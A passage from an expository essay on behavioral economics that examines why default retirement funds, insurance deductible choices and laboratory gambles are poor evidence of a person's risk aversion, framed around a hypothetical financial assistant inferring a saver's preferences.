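Later work has complicated the view, encouraged by Madrian and Shea's result, that a default could settle someone's savings for good. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from more than 100 US plans and a representative UK survey. Automatic enrollment raised participation and contributions after 12 months, as earlier studies had found, but by 36 months the average increase in savings was modest because employees without automatic enrollment had been catching up. In an earlier draft, Choukhmane (2019) also reports that people whom the default had pushed into saving early saved less later, so the predicted effect on lifetime wealth was negligible except for the lowest earners. Reuter, reviewing the wider literature, notes that some of the extra saving is financed with debt that an assistant connected only to the retirement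 account would not see.

This pattern lowers the estimated cost of opting out of a default. Earlier studies put that cost at thousands of dollars, because giving up years of retirement saving seemed expensive. Choukhmane puts it at around $250. A person who misses a year of contributions can make up for it by contributing more later, so they lose little by waiting, and a small obstacle is enough to explain the delay.

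The effect of a default fund also fades gradually. In the portfolio study, the gap between the two groups narrowed as employees who had started in the money market fund bought shares, but it averaged about 20 percentage points over the period the researchers observed. The average gap could narrow even if some employees never changed their holdings.

### Why 60 months are not 60 decisions

Suppose an assistant believes that a cautious saver is 1.5 times as likely as a bold one to pick the 20% fund when making a choice. If the assistant starts from even odds, one choice of that fund should move it to odds of 3 to 2 that the saver is cautious. If it counted each of the 60 months as a separate choice, it would raise 1.5 to the 60th power and get odds of about 37 billion to 1.

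In a real plan, last month's holding becomes this month's default, as it does in Choukhmane and de Silva's model. The calculation above would be right if the plan instead emptied the account every month and made the saver choose again. Both records contain 60 entries because the provider kept reporting the balance, even though the saver who read the brochure made only one decision and the other, who never opened it, made none.

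Long stretches without a change are also common. In any given year, only 16% of employees in the study's data changed where their contributions went. If everyone had the same 16% chance each year, 42% would go five years without a change, whatever they thought of their funds. This is a rough estimate, because the true chances differ from person to person and rise with time in the job, but the saver's record is clearly not unusual.

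Some months provide more evidence than others. If the employer replaced the fund menu and required everyone to choose, staying at 20% would be close to a fresh decision. A saver who opened the page listing the funds and then closed it at least had the chance to compare them. A change in the contribution rate shows that the saver was using the account, but not that they thought about shares. Even a saver who looked carefully might have kept the fund because a better one was not worth the effort of switching, so one month of good evidence narrows the range of γ without reducing it to 9.3.

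An untouched account can even make its owner seem to have changed their mind. A target-date fund sells stocks as its owner gets older. If someone stays in one for 20 years without looking at it, their equity share will fall, and an assistant that applied the portfolio rule each year would conclude that they were growing steadily more cautious.

### Inertia in health insurance

Inertia is easier to measure in health plans because their prices change every year, so a plan that was a good choice can become a poor one. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that had made a major change to its employees' insurance. LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014) explains one of the comparisons in plain language. When the premium for comprehensive cover rose, new employees were much less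 likely to choose it than employees who had joined a year earlier, many of whom already had that plan as their default. The two cohorts had about 1,500 people each and were almost identical in age, pay and similar characteristics. An observer who judged people's fear of medical bills by their current enrollment would have thought the earlier cohort more fearful.

Employees gave up an average of $2,032 a year by not switching to the best plan for them. Many had probably not compared that sum with the afternoon of paperwork that switching would take, because anyone who had would presumably have switched.

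A tool that got people to switch plans could make them worse off. In Handel's simulations, reducing inertia improved individual choices but left employees worse off overall, because it greatly worsened adverse selection, the tendency of people who expect high medical costs to buy the most generous cover. Suppose inertia keeps 100 healthy members, who cost $4,000 a year each, in a comprehensive plan with 100 sick members, who cost $10,000 each. The plan breaks even at a premium of $7,000. If half of the healthy members realize they would do better in a cheaper plan and leave, the average cost of those who remain is $8,000. The premium rises, more healthy members leave, and people who value comprehensive cover can lose access to it at a reasonable price.

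The result depends on the market. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* examines California's public insurance exchange, where four companies dominate and risk adjustment compensates insurers for covering sicker members. Removing inertia also worsened adverse selection there, but it forced insurers to compete for customers who would otherwise have stayed. Average premiums fell by 13.2%, and welfare rose by $902 per person per year. The gains were much smaller in simulations without the insurers' market power or without risk adjustment.

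An assistant that helps one employee switch health plans barely affects premiums, but one that helps most of a firm's employees switch could change them considerably. By contrast, a saver who moves retirement holdings from 20% to 60% in shares does not raise colleagues' fund costs, so the case for the move depends mainly on what that saver wants.

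## Insurance choices that overstate fear of risk

Active choices, such as which insurance policy to buy, can also mislead an assistant about a user's risk tolerance. Taken at face value, a common choice of home insurance makes ordinary homeowners look so afraid of risk that they should own almost no shares. An assistant that learned little from a default fund might still turn to the user's insurance. It looks like better evidence than an untouched account because new customers have to pick a policy, the options often differ only in price and cover, and people pay for the extra cover every year.

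### Paying $100 for $20 of cover

Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, examined about 50,000 policies from a large home insurer that offered deductibles of $1,000, $500, $250 and $100. With a $1,000 deductible, the average customer would have paid $616 a year. A $500 deductible cost $100 more and helped only in a year with a claim, when it saved the customer $500. Customers with that deductible made 4.3 paid claims a year per 100 policies, so the extra cover was worth an average of

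0.043 × $500 = $21.50

a year. At a price of $100, it was a fair deal only for a household that expected a claim every five years. Yet 48% of customers had the $500 deductible and another 35% had the $250 one. Those with a $250 deductible paid about $159 a year more than the $1,000 policy would have cost them, for cover worth about $37.

To find the γ that would explain these choices, Sydnor compared the expected utility of the policies on offer. If W is wealth, P the premium, D the deductible and π the chance of a claim, a policy is worth

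π × u(W − P − D) + (1 − π) × u(W − P).

A customer who chose the $500 deductible must have a γ high enough to prefer it to the $1,000 one, but low enough not to pay more for the $250 one. Sydnor had to assume a figure for wealth and tried several. With wealth of $50,000, the same as the saver's account, the typical customer's γ would have to be between 98 and 265. Richer people should mind a $500 loss less, so it takes even more risk aversion to explain why they would insure against it. At $1 million, the lower limit is about 2,000. It falls to 6 only at $5,000, an unlikely level of wealth for a homeowner.

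A γ of 98 is implausible for anyone. A person with that γ would accept $50,359 for certain instead of an even chance of having $50,000 or $100,000. Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics 14.13 Lectures 7 and 8*, reproduces Sydnor's tables and remarks that with a γ of just 30 "you would probably not even leave your house". Schilbach adds that economists often assume a γ between 0 and 2 because of how people behave when the stakes are large.

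Some customers had low deductibles because they had kept an old policy. Those insured for more than ten years hardly responded to the current price of a lower deductible, while newer customers did. But Sydnor calculated the limits on γ only for customers who had joined that year, and about 60% of them also took a deductible below $1,000. Inertia makes low deductibles more common, but it doesn't explain why so many new customers choose them.

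### Why small bets don't scale up

The problem goes beyond home insurance, and Matthew Rabin set it out in general form in 2000, in what economists call the calibration theorem. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility, never values an extra dollar more when they are richer, and would turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11 at any level of wealth. Rabin proved that they must also turn down any 50-50 bet that could lose them $100, even if they could win a billion dollars.

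A version of the proof needs only addition. Count the utility lost with the first $10 as one unit. Since the person refuses the bet, gaining $11 is worth at most one unit. Once they have the $11, they would refuse the bet again, so the next $11 is worth no more than the last $10 they received, which is at most 10/11 of a unit. Each further $11 is worth at most 10/11 of the $11 before it, so even an unlimited gain is worth no more than

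1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

Losses grow instead of shrinking. By the same reasoning, each $10 lost costs at least a tenth more than the $10 lost two steps earlier, so losing $100 costs at least

2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) ≈ 12.2 units.

No gain can make up for that. Schilbach illustrates the absurdity with the value of an extra dollar, which would fall by about 9% with every $21 of added wealth. Someone who became $900 richer would therefore value the next dollar less than 2% as much as before.

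The theorem applies only if the person would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, and someone might refuse it today but accept it with a little more money. But an assistant that assumes a constant γ can infer an implausibly high value from a single refusal. If a person with $20,000 turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, the assistant must conclude that their γ is above 18.2.

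In expected utility theory, people avoid risk only because extra dollars are worth less to them as their wealth grows, and over a few hundred dollars that value hardly changes. A homeowner with $50,000 in wealth and a γ of 2.5 would pay about $22.30 for the lower deductible, of which $21.50 is the average benefit and less than a dollar is for avoiding risk. The customers in Sydnor's study paid $100, so something else mostly explains their choice.

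One possible explanation is that people judge a bet by what they could gain or lose on it, without adding the result to everything they own. They could then hate losing $10 and still happily buy shares. This explanation is coherent, but it means that they have no single level of risk aversion, γ, that an assistant could infer from their choice of deductible and apply to their retirement account.

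### Loss aversion, probabilities and overlooked options

Sydnor's preferred explanation was that customers might measure losses from what they expected to spend, so that the premium feels like a normal bill and the deductible like a loss. He doubted that they had misjudged the risk, because they would have had to overestimate it enormously, and many had been with the company for over 15 years. He also thought a shortage of cash was unlikely, since the customers owned fairly expensive homes.

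Barseghyan and three co-authors came to a different view in *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013). They studied 4,170 households that chose deductibles for car collision, other car damage and home insurance, and used only each household's first choice to avoid the effects of inertia. Their method depends on menus with more than two deductibles. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim will pay up to $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. If it treats the chance as 10% and otherwise doesn't mind risk, it would pay another $25 to get down to $250. If it treats the chance correctly but finds large losses disproportionately painful, it would pay only another $18.61, because the further cut removes a less painful part of the loss.

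The households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%. Once the model allowed for this, the estimate of absolute risk aversion (γ divided by wealth) fell from 0.0129 to 0.00064, about a twentieth of its earlier value. For a household with a 5% chance of a claim, cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 is worth $25 on average. The remaining risk aversion alone raises what the household would pay to $35, the distorted probability alone to $56, and the two together to $75.

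Loss aversion of the kind Sydnor had in mind can't produce these numbers by itself. In the standard version, a household acts as if a chance μ were

μ + Λ × μ × (1 − μ),

where Λ measures how much it minds losses. Turning 2% into 8% takes a Λ of about 3, and the same Λ would turn 10% into 38%, far above the 16% that the researchers estimated.

The estimates of γ that remain after these corrections are not much use to an assistant. At wealth of $33,000, an absolute risk aversion of 0.00064 corresponds to a γ of about 21. But when the researchers assumed that γ was the same at every level of wealth and set average wealth at $33,000, they got an average γ of 0.37 in one version and 0.21 in another. Under the portfolio rule, a person with a γ of 0.37 should borrow four times their savings to buy more shares. The probability distortions remained large throughout. Deductibles seem informative about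 how people treat small risks but nearly useless for measuring γ.

The reason a household treats a 5% chance as 11% also matters. If it believes the chance is 11%, it is mistaken, and an assistant could help by showing it the real claim rate. If it knows the chance is 5% but gives it extra weight when deciding, the correct figure might not change its choice, and some people would consider the extra weight part of its preferences. Barseghyan and co-authors could not tell these cases apart because both lead to the same purchase.

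Customers may also have overlooked some of the deductibles on offer. Someone who looked only at the $500 and $250 policies and took the $500 one has declined extra cover. That puts an upper limit on their γ but no lower limit, so the figure of 98 no longer follows. In *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021) built a model in which each household picks the best option from a subset of the menu that researchers can't see. It fitted choices in the same three kinds of insurance better than a standard model in which every household considers the full menu.

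In their results, households are still strongly risk averse on average. They considered policies with less cover more often than those with more, so overlooking the cheap option doesn't explain why they bought expensive cover. However, the model assumes that households follow expected utility and know their chance of a claim, so any tendency to exaggerate that chance would show up as risk aversion. The two studies are therefore compatible.

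### What people misunderstand about their plans

An employee might reject a cheaper health plan with a high deductible because they wrongly believe it excludes their doctor. An observer who sees only the rejection will attribute it to fear of a large bill. Handel and Kolstad (2015), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, avoided this mistake by combining records of plan choices and medical claims with a survey of what people knew about their plans. This let them estimate risk aversion separately from the effects of missing information and expected hassle.

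Without the survey measures, the estimated average absolute risk aversion was 0.0016, as quoted from the paper in The Incidental Economist's *Health insurance for 'humans'*. Someone that cautious would accept an even chance of winning $1,000 only if they stood to lose less than about $367. If their wealth were $50,000, their coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) would be 80. Adding the survey measures reduced estimated risk aversion considerably. For a different menu of plans, the estimated harm from the extra financial risk people would bear was more than twice as large when the estimate left out what they misunderstood.

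Fear of risk cannot explain some insurance choices. Suppose two plans cover the same doctors and treatments, but one has a $1,000 deductible and the other has a $500 deductible and costs $600 a year more. The plan with the higher deductible saves $600 for someone who needs no care and still saves $100 for someone whose medical bills exceed $1,000. Economists say that this plan dominates the other because it is better in every case. No γ, however large, can explain why someone would choose the dominated plan, so a program that searched for the best-fitting γ would keep raising it without ever fitting the choice.

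In *Choose to Lose*, Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor (2017) studied the insurance choices of 23,894 employees at a large US firm. Most picked dominated plans, wasting the equivalent of 24% of their premiums. Because the long menu might have confused people, the researchers also ran experiments with simpler ones. Bhargava (2015) reports in slides on the work that most participants still chose dominated plans from a menu of four that differed only in deductible and price. Most could not work out basic differences in the plans' value.

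They did, however, seem to pick a plan that matched how healthy they felt and how much risk they thought they could tolerate, without comparing what the plans would cost them. A low deductible may therefore be a reasonable sign that someone thinks of themselves as cautious. But the calculated γ depends on the price they paid for the cover, which they may not have considered.

An assistant would often come across such plans. In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) found that at roughly half of the US firms offering both a high and a low deductible, the high-deductible plan dominated the other. Choosing it would typically have saved an employee more than $500 a year. They suggest this happens because employers pass on differences in average cost. If sicker employees prefer the low deductible, that plan costs more per member, and charging members the difference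 can raise its premium by more than the extra cover could pay back.

The same confusion could also link insurance to retirement saving. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) used 2014 to 2017 benefit records and an employee survey from a large public university to examine how choosing a dominated health plan is linked to giving up an employer's matching retirement contributions. A dislike of risk does not easily explain turning down matching money. If people who misunderstand their benefits make both mistakes, an assistant might mistake the pattern for a consistent attitude to risk. Confusion could even explain part of the small correlations that Einav and colleagues found between insurance and 401(k) choices.

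### Recent theory on complexity and deductibles

Some newer work treats the difficulty of a choice as something people dislike apart from its possible outcomes. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) provides a way to separate how much people value the outcomes from how much they dislike the structure of probabilities leading to them, and applies it to deductibles. A person might pay extra for a policy with no deductible because it leaves nothing to think about. This doesn't obviously explain why Sydnor's customers paid an extra $100 for a lower deductible. A $500 deductible leaves the same two possibilities as a $1,000 one, a claim or no claim, so a dislike that depended only on the number of possibilities would not account for their choice. The paper finds that different ways of specifying complexity lead to different predictions, so it mainly offers ways to test the explanation.

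*Risk-insurance parity* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about deductibles as evidence. It distinguishes weakly risk-averse people, who prefer the average outcome for certain to any gamble, from strongly risk-averse people, who also dislike any change that spreads outcomes further apart around the same average. The paper proves that an inclination to buy insurance with a deductible is not equivalent to either kind of risk aversion if the deductible is the only limit on cover. If contracts also cap the insurer's payment, and the inclination holds for every risk, deductible, cap and premium, it is equivalent to strong risk aversion. No real customer will make anything like that full set of choices. An assistant could not dismiss the result as a special case, because it covers preferences in general, including those that break the rules of expected utility, which describes insurance buyers poorly.

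Coverage caps also matter in practice. The title of *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance*, a recent study that uses Colorado policy data, refers to people's failure to attend to how much coverage they have. Suppose a homeowner pays $100 to lower the deductible by $500 but never notices that the policy's cap is $100,000 below the cost of rebuilding the house. An assistant would judge this person timid from the deductible alone but reckless from the cap alone.

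### Using an insurance γ to choose investments

Suppose an assistant ignores all this and applies the portfolio rule to the typical new customer who chose a $500 deductible. The table uses the lowest γ that would explain the choice, so it shows the largest holdings in shares that the rule would allow. Shares again earn an extra 6% with a volatility of 18%.

| Wealth assumed | Lowest γ that explains the deductible | Equity share under the rule | Amount in shares |
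|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 6 | 31% | $1,540 |
| $50,000 | 98 | 1.9% | $945 |
| $100,000 | 199 | 0.9% | $930 |
| $500,000 | 1,005 | 0.2% | $920 |
| $1,000,000 | 2,013 | 0.1% | $920 |

Someone with $1 million would put less in shares than someone with $50,000, though the amounts are similar because the deductible involves a fixed sum. The customer's choice of deductible shows how much they dislike a swing of a few hundred dollars, and the formula then treats every dollar at risk in the stock market the same way, whoever owns it.

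If the saver's true γ were 2.5, following the assistant's advice to hold 2% in shares instead of the ideal 74% would be as bad as losing about $1,050 a year. Leaving the default fund alone would do less harm, equivalent to losing about $590 a year.

The greater danger may be that the two readings seem to support each other. The 20% in shares suggests a γ of 9.3 and the deductible suggests one of at least 98, so an assistant might become more confident that the saver is cautious, and perhaps settle on a figure in between. But the employer may have chosen the fund, and the saver may have bought the low deductible because a 4% risk felt like 10%. In that case neither choice, alone or combined with the other, would be evidence of how much stock market risk the saver wants.

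The deductible still helps somewhat with prediction. A person who paid for a low deductible on their home may well want one on their car, since the stakes are similar. Even then, one purchase is weak evidence. When Barseghyan and co-authors simulated households' choices with and without the random variation in their model, the two sets of choices matched only about half the time.

Conversely, an assistant that knew the saver's γ was 2.5 would value the lower deductible at about $22 and recommend saving the $100. That is good advice for most people who can afford a $1,000 repair bill. The retirement account doesn't show whether the saver can, because they may not be able to withdraw that money without a penalty. Their checking account balance would be more useful here than any estimate of γ.

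## Telling a mistake from a taste

A homeowner who pays $100 for $21.50 worth of cover may be making a mistake, or may hate surprise bills. An assistant can't settle this by asking what a sensible person would do, because then everyone with unusual tastes would seem mistaken. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) offer a better standard. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but a perfect ability to optimize, would have chosen differently. If the saver holds 20% in shares because they want a quiet life, the choice isn't improvable, however much money it costs.

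### Three ways a decision can fail

The best choice is the option *x*, from the set *X* of everything on offer, that maximizes

*u*(*F*(*x*)),

where *F*(*x*) is the list of outcomes that *x* could lead to, with their probabilities, and *u* ranks such lists by the person's aims. (The ranking need not follow expected utility.) A person can have the wrong idea of *X* or *F*, can rank outcomes by something other than *u*, or can fail to find the option that comes out on top.

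A wrong idea of *X* or *F* is a misunderstanding, and so is not noticing that there is a decision to make. The saver who never opened the brochure has misunderstood in this sense, as has a saver who knows about the 20% fund but not the 60% one, or who thinks the government guarantees the default.

A saver who doesn't find the best option has failed to optimize. They may know what all ten funds in a plan hold but compare only two, or use a rough rule such as taking the cheapest. This is harder to detect than a factual mistake, because the saver could answer every factual question about the plan correctly.

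Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a failure of judgment, in which a person ranks outcomes by the wrong aims. Their example is the claim that people drink too much soda because they give too little weight to their health. A researcher could show that soda drinkers forget about their health when they buy, underestimate the risk of disease, or don't realize what the disease would do to their lives, but each of these is a misunderstanding. If a person knows all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it, the researcher has no facts left to show them. The same goes for a saver who understands both funds, knows what the cautious one is likely to cost by retirement, and still prefers it because they hate to see the balance fall. A financial adviser who called that choice irrational would only be stating a different preference.

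A choice made for a bad reason is poor evidence of what the person wants, but it may still be the right choice. Someone who picked the 20% fund because they liked its name might have picked it after careful study too.

An improvable choice is also not always a mistake, because thinking takes effort and a shortcut can be worth an occasional wrong answer. Suppose a new employee has a γ of 2.5 and only $2,000 in the account. Staying at 20% loses them about $24 a year, so they are right not to spend an afternoon worth $160 comparing funds. The choice is still improvable, because an assistant that could compare the funds in seconds would have picked a different one. But if most of the $160 is for paperwork that somebody has to do regardless of who compares the funds, the choice is not improvable, because even a perfect optimizer would have left such a small account alone.

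### Checking what people understood

Economists who want to learn what people value often first discard improvable choices and keep the rest, which they call the welfare-relevant domain, as evidence. A test that misses many improvable choices (false negatives) can still be useful for this purpose, because another test may catch them. Wrongly flagging good choices (false positives) is worse, because it discards evidence of what people want and can give an employer, a government or an assistant a reason to overrule them.

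Bernheim and colleagues compared three such tests in a series of experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people in the US each made 20 choices between two bags of tickets. In the simple risky tasks, one bag paid a fixed sum and the other paid $30 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The fixed sum was always $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average. For example, it was $16 or $14 when the gamble was a 50% chance of $30. Someone who cared only about averages would take the $16 but not the $14, and so would choose the safe option half the time.

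Subjects chose the safe option 74% of the time. Even if they always took it when it paid a dollar more than the gamble's expected value, they must have taken it in nearly half of the tasks where it paid a dollar less. For a person with $50,000, choosing $14 over an even chance of $30 implies a γ of more than 440. The experiment therefore reproduces the puzzle of the low deductible in the laboratory.

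It also reproduced the common ratio effect, which is closely related to the choices Allais devised. The researchers cut both probabilities to a fifth of their original values, so that subjects chose between, for example, a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30. Under expected utility, this can't change anyone's preference, because it divides both sides of the comparison by five. Yet subjects chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often.

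To test comprehension, the researchers had two-thirds of the subjects fill in a table of the probability and payment for every ticket color before each choice. Subjects got 11% of the tables for risky tasks wrong. Those with correct tables chose the safe option in 75% of the simple tasks, compared with 67% for those with errors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if confusion explained their caution. The common ratio effect was also stronger with correct tables, at 15 points compared with 8.

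The researchers then checked how many errors this test would catch, using tasks that had a right answer. These tasks had the same bags and colored tickets as the risky ones, but every ticket in a bag paid the same amount. A subject might choose between a certain $14 and a certain 0.5 × $30. The second is worth $15, so it is the better choice whatever the subject's attitude to risk. The table shows the results per 1,000 risk-free choices by subjects who filled in the tables first.

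| | Chose the larger sum | Chose the smaller sum |
|---|---|---|
| Table correct | 745 | 27 |
| Table wrong | 149 | 79 |

Wrong tables were a strong warning sign of a bad choice, but subjects with correct tables still made 27 of the 106 bad choices, or about a quarter, even though they only had to see which of two numbers was larger. Some may not have trusted their arithmetic. In the simple tasks, these subjects tended to pick the option that needed no calculation.

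The comprehension test probably misses more mistakes when there is real risk. No single risky choice is wrong for everybody, but some pairs of choices are hard to defend, such as choosing a gamble over $16 and then choosing $14 over the same gamble. Subjects did something like this in 6% of the cases where they faced both versions of a task, and the test flagged only a quarter of those reversals. The 75% figure is therefore good evidence that people did not simply misread the gambles, but it can't show that all of their caution is a matter of taste.

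### Two broader tests that disagree

A confidence test might catch errors that a quiz would miss. After each choice, subjects rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those who knew they had guessed or taken any kind of shortcut could report it with a low rating.

Treating a rating below 50 as a sign that a choice could be improved flagged 11% of the choices involving risk. Subjects had picked the safe option in 43% of the flagged choices and 78% of the others. This suggests that the bold choices were the doubtful ones, and discarding them would make people look even more averse to risk.

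Another approach is to check whether people make the same odd choices in risk-free tasks, where those choices can only be mistakes. If they do, perhaps the choices are also mistakes in risky tasks. Among subjects who filled in the tables only after making all their choices, 24% of risk-free choices were errors, and these followed patterns also seen under risk. In simple tasks, subjects chose the fixed sum 64% of the time when there was no risk and 76% when there was. A version of the common ratio effect also appeared in both kinds of task. By this reasoning, caution is the error, which is the opposite of what the confidence test implies.

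### What low confidence turned out to mean

To find out why the confidence test gave the opposite result, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 new subjects eight possible reasons for their doubts, with an example of each, and asked them to rate how much each one mattered. Four of the reasons imply that a better choice might be possible, such as not being sure what the options meant or having used an unreliable shortcut. The other four don't imply this, such as having no settled view of what one wants or finding the two options almost equally good.

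For risky choices, subjects gave their top rating to a reason for being unsure that implied a possible error 22% of the time, and to one that didn't 87% of the time. (The figures total more than 100% because of ties.) The most common reason, rated highest for half of the choices, was that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. People who take a gamble naturally feel less sure than people who take the guaranteed money, even if gambling was the right decision for them. In risk-free tasks, where that reason doesn't apply, subjects pointed to a possible error 52% of the time.

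Enke and Graeber, two economists whose own work relies on such confidence questions, challenge this result in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (2026). They argue that the reason "can't know what you'll get" is ambiguous. It might mean that subjects misread the question and reported doubt about the payout, or that the uncertain payout made it hard to decide. They repeated the survey with 206 people and asked those who gave this reason which they meant. In 74% of the answers where it was the top reason, people said that not knowing the payout made them unsure which option they preferred. They also examined 948 problems from another study, in which people had faced each choice five times. People contradicted themselves more often as a gamble's outcomes varied more widely.

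This is decent evidence that risk makes choices harder and that most people understood the question, but difficulty may not explain the whole pattern. Bernheim and colleagues estimated that subjects were unsure mainly because of the payout in 50% of the simple choices where they took the gamble and 26% of those where they took the money. Difficulty alone would not obviously create that gap, since the options are the same whichever one a person chooses, although those who gambled may have found the decision closer.

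For an assistant, the two sides differ less than they appear to. Enke and Graeber say they never meant low confidence to be a general detector of mistakes, and concede that some of their earlier writing was imprecise about this. They describe two unsure investors. One knows their γ but can't work out which option suits it, so better calculation would help. The other doesn't know their γ and makes the best decision they can without it, which is the same choice a planner with no more information would make. Many savers could be in the second position, and Enke and Graeber say they aren't fully certain of their own ideal equity share either.

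### Whether attitudes to risk are mostly confusion

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, uses the pattern test to argue a much bolder claim, that many familiar departures from valuing gambles at their average payoff are largely errors people make because gambles are hard to value. If that is right, a household that treats a 5% chance of a claim as if it were 11% is probably taking a mental shortcut, and an assistant would have little reason to respect the extra weight as a taste.

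Oprea asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box opened at random. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Oprea found each person's value by offering them a list of choices between the boxes and rising sums of money, and noting where they switched to the money.

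With lotteries, people showed a pattern psychologists have known for decades. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse with losses. They also demanded large possible gains to make up for possible losses. But they did much the same with mirrors. The distortion of small and large chances was on average 97% as strong as with lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People with large distortions in one kind of task tended to have them in the other (correlation 0.62).

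Making the arithmetic easier hardly changed the results, so Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly and value the boxes by feel. Oprea does not claim that people have no real attitudes to risk, and accepts that the shortcuts may be worthwhile because they save effort. When university students did the tasks for five times the usual stakes, the distortion in mirrors fell to 82% of its strength in lotteries, and loss aversion in mirrors fell to 54% of its strength in lotteries.

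The critics mainly complain that the experiment confused people. In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* (2025), Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu report that 75% of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. The other 25% largely valued mirrors correctly, but still valued lotteries with the usual distortions. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it.

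Simonsohn also explains how careless answers could produce the pattern. Someone who picks a number between $0 and $25 at random will say $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25 and far too little for a 90% chance. They will appear to distort probabilities without having thought about them. If the same people are careless with both lotteries and mirrors, their errors on the two will be correlated.

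Oprea (2025) argues in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics reached their result by looking at medians. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the average value given to a mirror was still wrong in the expected direction in every task, and about three-quarters of the errors went that way. The comprehension questions were also meant to teach. Participants got feedback after every wrong answer, and the error rate had more than halved by the last question. Oprea adds that the argument never required lotteries and mirrors to be the same, only that people's errors in one should predict their behavior in the other.

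The reply shows that the critics' test was too strict a measure of confusion, but people may still have answered carelessly. Averages are more sensitive to random answers than medians are. Random answers between $0 and $25 would go in the expected direction about 83% of the time in the tasks with small and large chances, so a figure of three-quarters does not rule them out.

Choices between two options avoid this problem, because random answers average 50%. Bernheim and colleagues ran an experiment using such choices with 1,200 people, and displayed the tasks the way Oprea did. The table compares it with their main experiment. In the risk-free columns, a subject who always took the larger sum would score 50%.

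| Simple tasks | Chose the fixed sum, risky | Chose the fixed sum, risk-free |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, tables filled in afterwards | 76% | 64% |
| Main experiment, tables filled in first | 74% | 55% |
| Oprea's display | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's display, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's display, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

Subjects stayed about equally cautious in the risky tasks throughout, but the behavior that looked like caution in the risk-free tasks faded as they understood those tasks better. In the main experiment, more than half of the wrong tables for risk-free tasks described at least one option as a gamble. People who think they are facing a gamble will use their attitude to risk, so their errors are not evidence against that attitude. Subjects also approached the two kinds of task differently. In another experiment, 82%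 said they had made calculations in the risk-free tasks, but only 48% said so for the risky ones.

This evidence favors Oprea's critics on the dislike of small gambles. It is less decisive about the rest of Oprea's claim, because Bernheim and colleagues did not test losses or ask people to state values. It also doesn't prove that the remaining caution is a taste, since people could be making some error that only arises when there is risk. The averages may also combine people who behave very differently. Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026), in *Complex for Whom?*, find that odd aggregate behavior can come from one group of people who see the problem in a particular way. An assistant would still need to learn whether its particular user belongs to that group.

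### Testing the saver

The comprehension check is the easiest of the three tests to adapt to a retirement account. The assistant could ask what the saver thinks the fund holds, whether they know what else the plan offers, and roughly what they would lose if shares fell by 30% (about $3,000). If the saver has no idea, the assistant should stop treating the 20% as evidence of caution.

A failure would justify no more than that. In the risk-free tasks, an assistant that reversed every choice with a wrong table would have corrected 79 bad decisions in every 1,000 and spoiled 149 good ones. Leaving those choices alone would have been better, even though a confused choice is weak evidence of what someone wants. For the same reason, a saver who has never heard of the 60% fund may still be better off without it.

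The questions have to be about things that matter to the saver. Someone who cares only about the worst likely year could understand the fund well enough for their own purposes but be unable to state its volatility, so asking for that number would wrongly flag them as not understanding it.

A saver who passes the test may have learned about the fund only last week, in which case the answers don't show what they knew 60 months ago. They may even learn during the conversation. Subjects who filled in the tables first made errors in 11% of the risk-free tasks, compared with 24% for those who filled them in at the end. If the saver now understands both funds and decides to keep the 20% one, the assistant can learn from that new decision.

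An assistant could also ask how sure the saver is that the fund suits them, but a confidence rating alone would be of little use. People feel surer of safe choices, so an assistant that questioned only unsure savers would tend to challenge those with 60% in shares and not those with 20%, whichever group had chosen well. High confidence doesn't rule out a mistake either, since people often hold misconceptions confidently. The saver's reason for being sure or unsure is more useful. "Nobody knows what the market will do" is no sign of error, but if the saver says "I don't really know what's in it", the assistant should return to the comprehension test.

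The pattern test is the hardest to apply. Oprea's boxes were built to imitate a kind of risky choice, but the saver's account shows only five years without a change. A closer match would be neglect where risk plays no part. Suppose the saver also keeps $10,000 they don't need for bills in a checking account that pays no interest, when the same bank offers an insured savings account at 4% with instant transfers. That costs them $400 a year, and dislike of risk can't explain it. An assistant with access to both accounts could reasonably suspect that inattention explains the retirement fund too. But people who neglect their checking account may still have read the brochure, so the assistant would have reason to trust the 20% less, but not yet to recommend 60%.

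## Judging welfare by choices alone

Reasons to doubt the saver's 20% do not favor any other figure. To recommend 70%, an assistant needs a rule for turning conflicting choices into a judgment about welfare. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a rule that needs no theory of how the saver thinks. The rule ranks one option above another only if every relevant choice is consistent with that ranking, and otherwise leaves the two unranked.

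### Options, frames and the relation P*

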